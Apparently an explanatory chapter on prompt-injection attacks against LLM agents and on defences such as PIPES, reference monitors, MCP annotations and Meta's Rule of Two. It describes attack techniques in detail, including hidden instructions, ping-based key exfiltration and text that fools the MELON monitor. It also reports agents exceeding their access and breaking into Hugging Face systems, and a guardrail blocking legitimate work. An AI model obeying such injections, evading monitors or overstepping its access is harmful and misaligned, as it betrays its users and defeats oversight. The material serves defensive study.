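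The assessing model then applies two checks. The prior check tests whether a unit contains the kind of information it is supposed to contain. Tags may describe noodles but may not contain a platform rating, so the false tag fails. The provenance check tests whether a unit contradicts information from a more trusted source. The false tag also fails this check, because the platform's own field gives 3.9. A unit does not violate this check just because its source has low trust, since otherwise the merchant could not describe its food at all.

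In symbols, the static version is

(v^prior, v^hier) = LLMAssess(X_assess; X_ref, C_T, q_T)

where X_assess is the set of free-text values, X_ref the trusted reference values, C_T the contracts for tool T, and q_T the ranking of its sources. For each unit i, v_i^prior is 1 if the unit fails the prior check and v_i^hier is 1 if it fails the provenance check. A unit passes only if both are 0. One call to the language model produces all the verdicts.

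Emails, files and web pages need a different approach, because an email can legitimately be about almost anything. Here a unit is a whole region with one author, such as a message, a review or a section of a page. Ordinary code attaches the best available evidence of who wrote it, for instance a sender address that the mail system has authenticated. The assessor also reads up to 12 messages of the agent's history to narrow down what to expect. If the agent opened the inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, a site where programmers store software, the assessor should expect a message from GitHub containing a code. A message from someone else that supplies its own code would not meet that expectation.

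The history also helps with ordinary requests between people. A message asking its reader to forward an invoice is normal mail, and the assessor is instructed not to flag text just because it makes a request. It should flag text that tries to control the agent, impersonates another source or supplies facts outside the sender's role.

Finally, PIPES handles the units that failed. A developer could have it attach a warning, block the whole result or ask a person. In the experiments, it removed each failing unit completely and kept the rest, because rewriting a unit might introduce false content or hide where the text came from. As a result, the agent can lose an entire email because of one bad sentence.

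### How well PIPES worked

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on six sets of tasks from two benchmarks. VitaBench supplied the food delivery, in-store services and travel booking tasks, with 135 attacks in total. AgentDyn supplied the shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, with 20 attacks for each set. In every attack, the attacker could change only one part of one tool result.

The attacker was an adaptive language model with up to ten attempts per case. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning and proposed tool calls, as well as the defence's reasoning and verdict, which is more than most real attackers would get. It used this information to rewrite its text for the next attempt.

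The main agent ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. A second round of runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the six sets equal weight in its averages. Utility measures how well the agent did its normal tasks when nobody was attacking.

| Defence | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: utility | Luna: attack success | Luna: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
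| Action guardrail | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions. DRIFT does something similar and also checks each proposed action against a plan with minimal permissions. With Gemma, the action guardrail stopped nearly all the AgentDyn attacks but let through 29% to 50% of those on VitaBench. Many VitaBench attacks change only a detail of an action the user requested, such as a quantity or a delivery address, which may explain why a guardrail that reviews actions missed so many. The guardrail also blocked legitimate work, and Gemma's utility on the shopping and GitHub tasks fell from 95% to 70%.

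The rise in utility under PIPES, from 90.6% to 92.5%, is probably noise. Most of it comes from the shopping and GitHub sets, where one extra task out of 20 moves the score by five points. The fall in attack success is far too large to be noise. Only 4 of the 195 attacks on the Gemma agent got past PIPES.

But the VitaBench attacks suited PIPES by design. Kariyappa and colleagues discarded any case where an ordinary value allowed by the field's contract could have achieved the attacker's goal. This isolated the attack they wanted to study, but it also left only attacks that had to overstep the field's role, which PIPES checks for. A merchant who tags a spicy dish as "mild" stays within that role, and the user who asked for mild noodles could easily get the wrong order. The researchers acknowledge that a false value can pass if it fits the field, comes from the expected source and contradicts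 nothing more trusted. Similarly, PIPES would not protect the email assistant if Dana herself gave the wrong street address.

They also leave some attacks to future work, including false claims spread over several fields and false evidence of authorship. The assessor is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool it as well as the agent.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

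Defences against prompt injection have often failed once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original reports for most of these defences gave attack success rates near zero.

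Nasr and colleagues argue that the original tests were too easy. Many researchers had reused a fixed list of known attacks, some of which they had already used to train their defence. A real attacker who fails will try something else. Nasr and colleagues therefore ran attacks in a loop that proposes a text, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. Some loops used reinforcement learning, and others used a search in which a language model suggested changes. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

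Several of the defences try to restore the boundary between instructions and data that the context lacks. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's, and repeating the user's request does not help much against that kind of attack.

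Training the model to resist injections did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. StruQ, another defence that relies on training, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tested. Many of the successful attacks on trained models imitated system-level text, which is possible because the real system prompt and the attacker's text share one sequence.

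Filters that screen text before it reaches the model were slightly harder to beat. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against a fourth, PIGuard. Some of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes, including one that claimed company policy required deleting a file after a calendar change. This note combines the two attacks, because its false claim about company policy serves as an instruction. A filter strict enough to catch such notes would also block many legitimate ones.

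MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON infers that the data caused the call. The search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about this method. When given full information, it found texts with instructions for the agent to behave normally during the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

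These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks. Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they wanted to learn whether a defence can be broken, not how many resources that takes. They accept that filters take few resources to run and are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

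The results from Nasr and colleagues are a reason for caution about PIPES. Kariyappa and colleagues followed the advice to use an adaptive attacker, but they used a Gemma model with ten attempts and no human attackers. On the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time. The 2.3% is therefore best read as the success rate of one moderately strong attacker.

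### Injection rates in 2026

Developers have also made the models themselves harder to inject, and some now publish success rates in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, is the source of an unusually broad comparison, based on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts:

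| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt worked 3.1% of the time, while at least one of 15 attempts worked 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for p = 0.031 and k = 15 is about 38%. The measured rate is lower, most likely because every attempt fails in some cases, while a few attempts are enough in others. A single-attempt rate is therefore not a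 safe basis for calculating the risk from repeated attacks. For the email assistant, making 15 attempts could take only 15 emails.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, instructions hidden in content that an agent processes succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna did best here but was the weakest model in Gray Swan's test, so a model's resistance depends partly on who wrote the attacks. When OpenAI's automated attacker instead played a user trying to override higher-priority instructions, it succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

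An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend as much on its input channel as on its model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

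Opus 5 did much better with web content. The Decoder reports that no attack on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported progress in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 too.

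Companies are still hard to compare because they publish different amounts of detail about their injection tests. A VentureBeat survey of safety documents found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported how attack success grew with repeated attempts in three of its tests. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one setting, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

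Schneier concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much easier. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) came to a similar view after 6,000 injection attempts failed. He accepted that training had made the attacks much harder, but noted that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He would not deploy an agent where one successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

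## What the agent can do

What an agent can do determines whether one successful injection can cause irreversible damage. If an attacker fools the model, the harm comes either from a user believing its text or from software acting on it.

### How a tool call becomes an effect

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, a survey of tool use by language models, define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model writes the function's name and the values of its arguments. In the workshop task, the call that sends the email could look like this:

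```
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "priya@example.org",
    "subject": "Thursday's workshop",
    "text": "It's at the community hall..."
  }
}
```

Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness turns this text into an email in several steps:

1. It parses the text and looks up the tool. If no tool has that name, the call fails.
2. It compares the arguments with the tool's schema, a formal description of what the tool accepts. For example, the recipient must have the form of an email address.
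3. It applies any permission rules, and may ask the user to approve the call.
4. It attaches the credentials, such as the login token for the mail account. The model does not need to see them.
5. It runs the tool's code, which passes the message and the token to the mail server. The server checks the token and sends the message.
6. It adds the result, or an error message, to the context.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects a client inside the harness to servers that offer tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which covers tool calls, requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. It also recommends that clients show the user a call's arguments before sending them, in case the call would leak data. If a tool rejects an argument, such as a departure date in the past, the client should pass the error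 to the model as an observation so that the model can correct the call.

The schema check covers only the form of a call, so it accepts an attacker's address as well as Priya's. The mail server can't distinguish them either, because the token shows only that the request comes from software the user has authorised. Step 3 is the last point where the call can be compared with what the user wanted. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, recommends treating the model's output as a proposal that must pass fixed policy checks before anything with side effects runs.

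### Tools that perceive, act and compute

Wang and colleagues sort a model's tools by function. Perception tools collect information from the environment, such as the current time. Action tools change the environment, for example by posting on a website. Computation tools do work that need not involve the environment, such as arithmetic or translation. A model with only computation tools arguably isn't an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, because it neither perceives nor affects its environment.

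One tool can belong to several categories. A search engine computes which documents match a query and also brings back text from the web. Their clearest example is SQL, the standard language for working with databases, because a single statement can do all three. This one is similar to theirs:

`INSERT INTO totals SELECT team, COUNT(*) FROM staff GROUP BY team`

A single SQL statement can read the rows of a table `staff`, count how many belong to each team, and write the results into another table, `totals`. A tool that runs SQL could therefore be harmless in one call and delete a company's records in the next. Allowing or forbidding the whole tool is too crude. The harness has to examine each statement, or the database administrator has to give the agent a read-only account.

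"Action" has a narrower meaning in this classification than in the agent loop, where every tool call is an action because the harness carries it out. Of the email assistant's tools, `save_note` and `send_message` are action tools, and the other three are mainly for perception. The categories describe a tool's purpose, but a perception tool can still have side effects. Reading a message can mark it as read, and a web page request can carry private data in the address.

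### Annotations in the Model Context Protocol

A client that connects to an unfamiliar MCP server receives the name, description and schema of each tool the server offers. Since March 2025, the server can also send annotations, which are optional labels for how each tool behaves. These consist of a display title and four true-or-false labels.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | How a client might use it |
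|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not change its environment | false | skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may delete or overwrite, not just add | true | show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call has no further effect | false | retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with outside parties, such as websites | true | check the output for untrusted content if true |

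By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may delete data, do something new each time it runs, and contact outsiders. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog reports that many servers provide no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

The clients that do use annotations handle them differently. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), a post that also promotes an MCP security product, reports that the coding assistant VS Code Copilot asks for confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only. ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs read-only tools in parallel.

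An annotation is only a claim by whoever runs the server. A malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files, and a client that trusted the annotation would not ask the user first. The standard therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

This rule was a compromise. When Basil Hosmer of Anthropic proposed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Hosmer thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The final standard calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably base rules on their hints. But according to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

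Even accurate hints describe the email assistant's tools poorly. `send_message` adds an email and deletes nothing, so its developer could correctly set `destructiveHint` to false, although nobody can take back an email that a stranger has read. The developer could mark `fetch_page` as read-only, and a client might then let it contact any website without asking the user. Both tools have `openWorldHint` set to true, although `fetch_page` brings in text from strangers and `send_message` can send them the user's secrets. Dumbris criticises `openWorldHint` for combining these two risks, and points out that no annotation marks a tool that reads private data.

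He reports that MCP developers proposed separate labels for these cases in a March 2026 discussion. `sensitiveHint` would mark access to private data, `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, and `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI have also written a formal proposal on trust and sensitivity.

None of these labels has become part of the standard. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to discuss the proposals and listed four, all still drafts. The changes listed for the July 2026 revision include no new annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers' target date for the next revision is 30 March 2027.

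Better labels would still not enforce anything. The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running the tool) to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out. A label on one tool also cannot show what an agent could do by combining it with others. The post gives the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what else the agent can do.

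### Declared and effective capability

An agent's tool list and tool descriptions define its declared capability. Its effective capability is everything it can bring about with its tools, credentials and network access, whether or not anybody intended it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations went well beyond their intended access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

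An analyst can find an agent's effective capability by going through the resources it might reach. Chen and colleagues list nine such resources, which they call capability surfaces. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the email assistant.

| Capability surface | What the email assistant can do |
|---|---|
| Filesystem: local files and directories | nothing through its tools |
| Shell and processes: running commands and programs | nothing through its tools |
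| Network: outbound connections and calls to online services | request any web address, and send any text to any email address |
| Browser: open sessions and cookies | nothing, as long as `fetch_page` does not use the user's browser |
| Credentials: passwords, tokens and other secrets | use the mail account's token, and read any password, login code or reset link in the inbox |
| Cloud: online infrastructure | whatever a link or an email can set off |
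| Code repositories and release systems | post comments on sites that accept replies by email |
| Memory stores: saved notes and document collections | put a note in the context of every later task |
| Physical actuators: devices with effects in the real world | nothing directly |

Several of these entries do not appear in any tool description. For example, none of the five tools is described as able to log in to other services. But many services email sign-in or confirmation links to their users, and some of these links take effect as soon as somebody opens them. The assistant can search for such a message, read it and open the link. Together, the tools therefore give the assistant some control over accounts that its developer may never have thought about, even though each tool does only what its description states.

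The nine surfaces suit coding agents better than office assistants because they don't include the user's mailbox or the people who trust the user. If an office assistant emails a colleague from the user's account to ask for an urgent payment, it uses only the `send_message` tool, and the colleague sends the money because they believe the message.

The gap can also be in the code or the credentials. Chen and colleagues warn that a tool may do more than its schema shows. The assistant's token might permit deleting mail as well as reading and sending it. The five current tools give the assistant no way to use that permission, but a bug in one of them or a new tool could.

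Researchers rarely measure whether an agent's use of tools goes beyond its declared scope. Chen and colleagues examined ten benchmarks for agent security, and none tested for this. Such a test would need a formal statement of what each tool is allowed to do, and none of the ten benchmarks had one.

### The confused deputy

An attacker does not need to steal an agent's credentials if the agent will use them on the attacker's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler on a shared commercial computer had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

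Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from the computer's operator and took a file name from the user. Every access check worked as designed, but nothing linked the file name to the user's own permissions.

The email assistant is in the same position. The newsletter's sender cannot read the user's inbox or send mail from the user's account, but the assistant can do both. If text in the newsletter gets the assistant to forward a medical letter, the mail server receives a valid token and an ordinary request. A language model can also be confused in a further way, because a stranger may supply the whole idea for the action, whereas the compiler's user supplied only a file name. Chen and colleagues apply the term "confused deputy" to any case where an agent uses a tool beyond or against its intended purpose.

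They blame much of the damage on ambient authority, which is access that a program has because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it. In their example, a developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues on a GitHub project and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's Amazon cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's version history. The agent runs with all the developer's permissions, so each step works as an ordinary local operation, and only legitimate-looking tool calls appear in the logs.

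Stricter identity checks would not prevent this. MCP, for instance, advises that a server with user accounts should not treat an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, as proof of permission, and should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. This stops one customer from opening another's basket, but it does not stop an agent from using its own customer's basket for an attacker, because that agent is a legitimate caller.

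Chen and colleagues recommend replacing inherited access with explicit grants that are limited in scope and time. For the workshop request, the harness could give the assistant permission to send one email to Priya. The assistant would then be unable to email a stranger, even if a hostile newsletter contained instructions to do so. The newsletter might still cause the assistant to send Priya the medical letter. Preventing that requires information flow control, which tracks where data came from and who may receive it.

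### Enforcement at the action boundary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two security groups. They argue that an agent's security must not depend on how its model behaves. An operating system denies a program access to other users' files, however well written the program seems, and the researchers want the model treated the same way. They don't assume that the model resists injection or even shares its user's goals, so the protection should hold for any model.

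Checks on an agent's actions belong at the action boundary, the interfaces through which the agent reaches or affects protected resources, including file access, commands, network connections and changes to stored data. A reference monitor at this boundary compares each request with a security policy and permits or rejects it. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive.

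Suppose the policy for the workshop task allows the assistant to search and read the inbox, open the web page that Dana linked to, and send one email to Priya. An injection in the newsletter causes the model to propose sending a medical letter to a stranger. The monitor rejects the call because the recipient is not Priya. It doesn't need to detect the injection to do this. The researchers do not count a prohibited action as a security violation if the monitor blocks it before execution.

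For this to work, every request has to go through the monitor, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. If the monitor checked only `send_message`, the model could put part of the letter into a web address and pass it to `fetch_page`. The policy also has to follow least privilege, because a monitor gives no protection if its policy lets the model email anyone. The monitor itself has to withstand attack by the model, just as an operating system has to handle any request that a hostile program makes. A small monitor built for one purpose is easier to protect.

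A single permission can undo such a policy, as a flaw in Claude Code showed. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but allowed `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without it. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name of the computer to ping. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server. The researchers attribute the leak partly to a failure of least privilege, since the agent may not have needed to run every command with any arguments at any time. Of the 11 real attacks in their table, they mark six as breaching least privilege and three as breaching complete mediation.

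Training makes the model less likely to propose a harmful action, and a reference monitor limits what happens when the model proposes one anyway. The two work well together, although some developers would rather rely on better models and have a reason to, given the low injection rates of 2026.

A harder objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. The researchers reply that past escapes happened because developers had applied the principles incompletely, not because containment is impossible. This reply is difficult to test, because after any escape one can point to a request that nobody checked. Their stronger argument is practical: a person can read a policy and see why the monitor rejected an action. Tightening a policy also never permits an action that the old policy prohibited, as long as the monitor works correctly and the rules keep their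 meaning. A new model, however, may follow malicious instructions that the old one resisted, and Claude Opus 5.5 did get worse at resisting some of them.

### Deriving permissions from an open-ended request

The reference monitor needs a policy, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write one reliably for an agent. A policy for an Android app is easier to write because the app performs a fixed set of tasks. Its developer chooses from a list of permissions, and the user can review them when installing the app. An agent's user describes a task in ordinary language, and what the task requires may become clear only while the agent is working, as with Dana's link in the workshop example.

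The policy also has to be more precise than the request. A user may want the assistant not to "share anything sensitive", but the monitor receives only a tool name and some arguments. The researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. Even "send Priya the address" requires the monitor to determine which email address belongs to Priya. A policy that takes her email address from the user's contacts would block a message to a false address. If the policy instead accepts any email address the assistant finds in the inbox, the newsletter can supply a false one, and the monitor will approve the message.

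Ideally, the request and the formal policy would allow exactly the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. The researchers call this mutual entailment. No program can check it with certainty, because ordinary language is ambiguous. They suggest three more modest goals: specifying what terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted site" refer to, restricting the language of requests or policies enough to make the check reliable, and limiting how far a policy can depart from the request it is based on.

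A developer could instead ask another language model to write the policy or to judge each action as it comes. The researchers object that such a model gives no precise guarantee and that an attacker can try to fool it too. In tests by Kariyappa and colleagues, DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan with minimal permissions, stopped most of the attacks on the Gemma agent but reduced the agent's utility somewhat. This is an improvement, but it falls far short of the guarantee that a reference monitor is meant to provide.

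If the model writes the policy before the agent reads anything from outside, an attacker can't influence it through what the agent reads. But the policy then has to cover Dana's link in advance, perhaps with a rule such as "open pages linked in a message from the organiser". The harness has to identify the organiser, and anyone who takes over Dana's account gains the same permission.

### Human approval

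When the policy cannot settle a case, the harness can ask the user. MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* nevertheless lists people among the weak points of a secure system. Users approve requests they don't understand, administrators write policies that are too generous, and developers introduce bugs into the monitor. The paper identifies this kind of weakness in two of its 11 attacks.

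Approval works only if the user can see what is wrong. They might notice an unknown recipient, but probably not a false address under Priya's name, unless they remember the real one. A request to open a web page may show a URL several lines long, with private data encoded somewhere in it. The user may also have read the same false claim as the assistant and approve the action because of it.

The number of approval requests also matters, since nobody will carefully examine hundreds of tool calls. The Model Context Protocol post reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes much of the need for approval, but only about 17% of its users turn it on.

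A reference monitor can interrupt the user only when a case needs their attention. It could let the assistant search the inbox without approval, block any attempt to forward the entire inbox, and ask the user only about new recipients. The approval request could also show where the recipient's address came from. A user who reads "this address for Priya comes from a newsletter you received today" is much more likely to spot the attack than one who sees only Priya's name and an approve button.

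## Which combinations of inputs and actions are dangerous

A developer needs a threat model to decide which cases deserve the user's attention. A threat model describes who might attack a system, how they could get in and what damage they could do. The lists of inputs and actions leave out what happens between the two, so threat models for agents usually add at least one stage between them.

### Attacks sorted by component

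*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the part of the agent they target. A trap is content placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect an agent that reads it. The examples in the table apply the paper's six classes to the email assistant.

| Target | Class of trap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | content injection | a newsletter contains instructions in white text on a white background |
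| Reasoning | semantic manipulation | a venue's page praises itself in authoritative language, and the assistant recommends it |
| Memory and learning | cognitive state | a web page contains a false fact, which the assistant saves as a note |
| Action | behavioural control | an email openly tells the assistant to forward private mail |
| Groups of agents | systemic | thousands of assistants read the same false notice and flood one office with email |
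| The human overseer | human-in-the-loop | a misleading summary persuades the user to approve a payment |

Reasoning has its own class because an attack can work without containing a command. A model that summarises a page full of confident praise tends to repeat the praise, and a filter that looks for instructions won't catch it. Memory has its own class because a poisoned note or document can keep influencing the agent in later sessions, even after the page it came from is gone.

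The evidence is stronger for some of the six classes than for others. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the page code changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. They describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. The paper's wording is safer to rely on than Franklin's stronger claim on social media, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks.

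Google's security map for agents, *Focus on Agents*, divides them differently, into four parts: the application and its perception of inputs, a reasoning core that makes plans, an orchestration layer, and response rendering. The reasoning core needs to be separate because the agent revises its plan after each result, and outside text could change the plan at each revision. Google puts memory in the orchestration layer with tools and retrieved documents because all three are outside the reasoning core and an attacker can target them.

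Response rendering, the step in which an application displays the agent's answer, can leak private data. This risk is easy to overlook because replying to the user seems harmless. Suppose the email assistant's reply contains an image whose web address includes a line from a private email. When the application loads the image, it sends that line to whoever runs the server at that address.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses only three layers: perceive, reason and act. AWS argues that reasoning needs its own layer because a model's decisions are probabilistic and require specialised controls, while conventional software security can cover most of the other two layers. But AWS lists prompt injection under perception, and conventional security only partly protects against it. A mail server can verify who sent a message, but the attack succeeds when the model treats the message as an instruction,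 which happens in the reasoning layer.

AWS counts memory as part of reasoning, so the three schemes put memory in three different places. Each placement is defensible because analysts can draw the agent's boundary differently, which is also why `save_note` can be either an action or an internal change. An analyst who combines schemes should check that the combination still covers stored notes.

### Why the entry point and the method need separate records

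A more serious problem with sorting attacks by component is that one attack can fit several classes. If white text in a newsletter makes the assistant forward a medical letter, the attack is content injection because of how the attacker hid the text and behavioural control because of what the text caused. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes may overlap. They even separate some traps by visibility, so an instruction to ignore safety rules belongs under perception if the page code hides it and under action if anyone can read it.

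Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, deal with this problem in a survey of attacks on robots and other agents that act in the physical world. They define an attack surface as the earliest boundary at which an attacker can directly make part of the system untrustworthy. The attack mechanism is the technique used there. Their record of an attack has four parts:

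A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

B₀ is the first boundary the attacker compromises, M is the mechanism, P is the path the attack then takes through the system, and E is the final effect on security.

A robot might pass a sign with a malicious instruction on it. The camera works and the robot reads the words correctly, but its model wrongly treats them as a command. Liu and colleagues record the entry point of this attack as the physical environment. If the attacker instead shines a light into the camera to corrupt the image, the entry point is the sensor. Both attacks may end with the robot driving into a wall, so classifying attacks by outcome would group them together, even though a better camera would help against only the second.

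The same record works for the newsletter. Its subject line enters through the result of `search_inbox` (B₀), the mechanism is prompt injection (M), the path runs through the model's next choice to a `send_message` call (P), and the effect is a loss of confidentiality (E). If the subject line gives a false address for Priya instead of an instruction, B₀ stays the same and M becomes state corruption. If the instruction is on the community hall's website, M stays the same but B₀ becomes the result of `fetch_page`. A defender who wrote down only "prompt injection" would not know which channel to restrict, while writing down only "subject line" might lead them to install a filter that misses false claims.

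Separating how an attack enters an agent from what it achieves also helps in interpreting test results. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark in which simple injections in web content partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios. Attackers achieved their full goal much less often. The 86% figure measures how often attacks got started, so treating it as the rate of actual harm would overstate the risk.

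Liu and colleagues classified 58 attacks and 61 defences, from work up to 15 August 2026, by twelve attack surfaces. Research on attacks concentrates on perception and action interfaces, while defences cluster around actions and run-time checks. Long-term memory, networking and trust between robots get much less attention. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure what researchers study, which may differ from what attackers do. Deciding which boundary an attack compromised first also takes judgement, particularly when a single model turns camera images directly into movements and exposes no stages in between.

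This record describes an attack that somebody has already thought of. A developer choosing tools for a new agent needs a way to find dangerous designs before anyone has attacked them. Franklin and colleagues come close to providing one when they describe how data can be stolen through an agent. They give three conditions: the attacker controls some of the input, the agent can read sensitive data, and the agent can write to a tool or communication channel. A developer can easily check each condition from the lists of inputs and actions.

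### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already turned those conditions into a warning for people who connect tools to a language model. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

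Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel for sending data out are each common and useful by themselves. If an agent has no access to private data, an attacker has nothing to steal. If no untrusted content reaches the agent, the attacker has no way to instruct it, and without an outward channel the agent can't send the data to the attacker.

The three conditions apply to an agent's tools taken together. In the email assistant, `read_message` supplies both private data and untrusted content, because the same inbox holds medical letters and newsletters. Either `send_message` or `fetch_page` completes the trifecta, so removing only one of them leaves all three conditions met. Willison's list of outward channels also includes loading an image and giving the user a link to click.

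Adding a tool can complete the trifecta but cannot remove any part of it. This matters for MCP because it encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. The maker of an email tool cannot know that the user will also install a browser, so Willison argues that users who mix tools have to avoid the combination themselves. Sometimes a single supplier provides all three parts, as GitHub did with its MCP server. The server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish the code by creating a pull request.

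Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which did not require making the model better at recognising an attack.

But the trifecta covers only theft. An agent that deletes files or sends abusive messages on an attacker's instructions does harm without leaking anything.

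### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to those cases. It uses three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these in a session, and each new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Even the most resistant models of 2026 sometimes fail, so developers arguably cannot do this yet.

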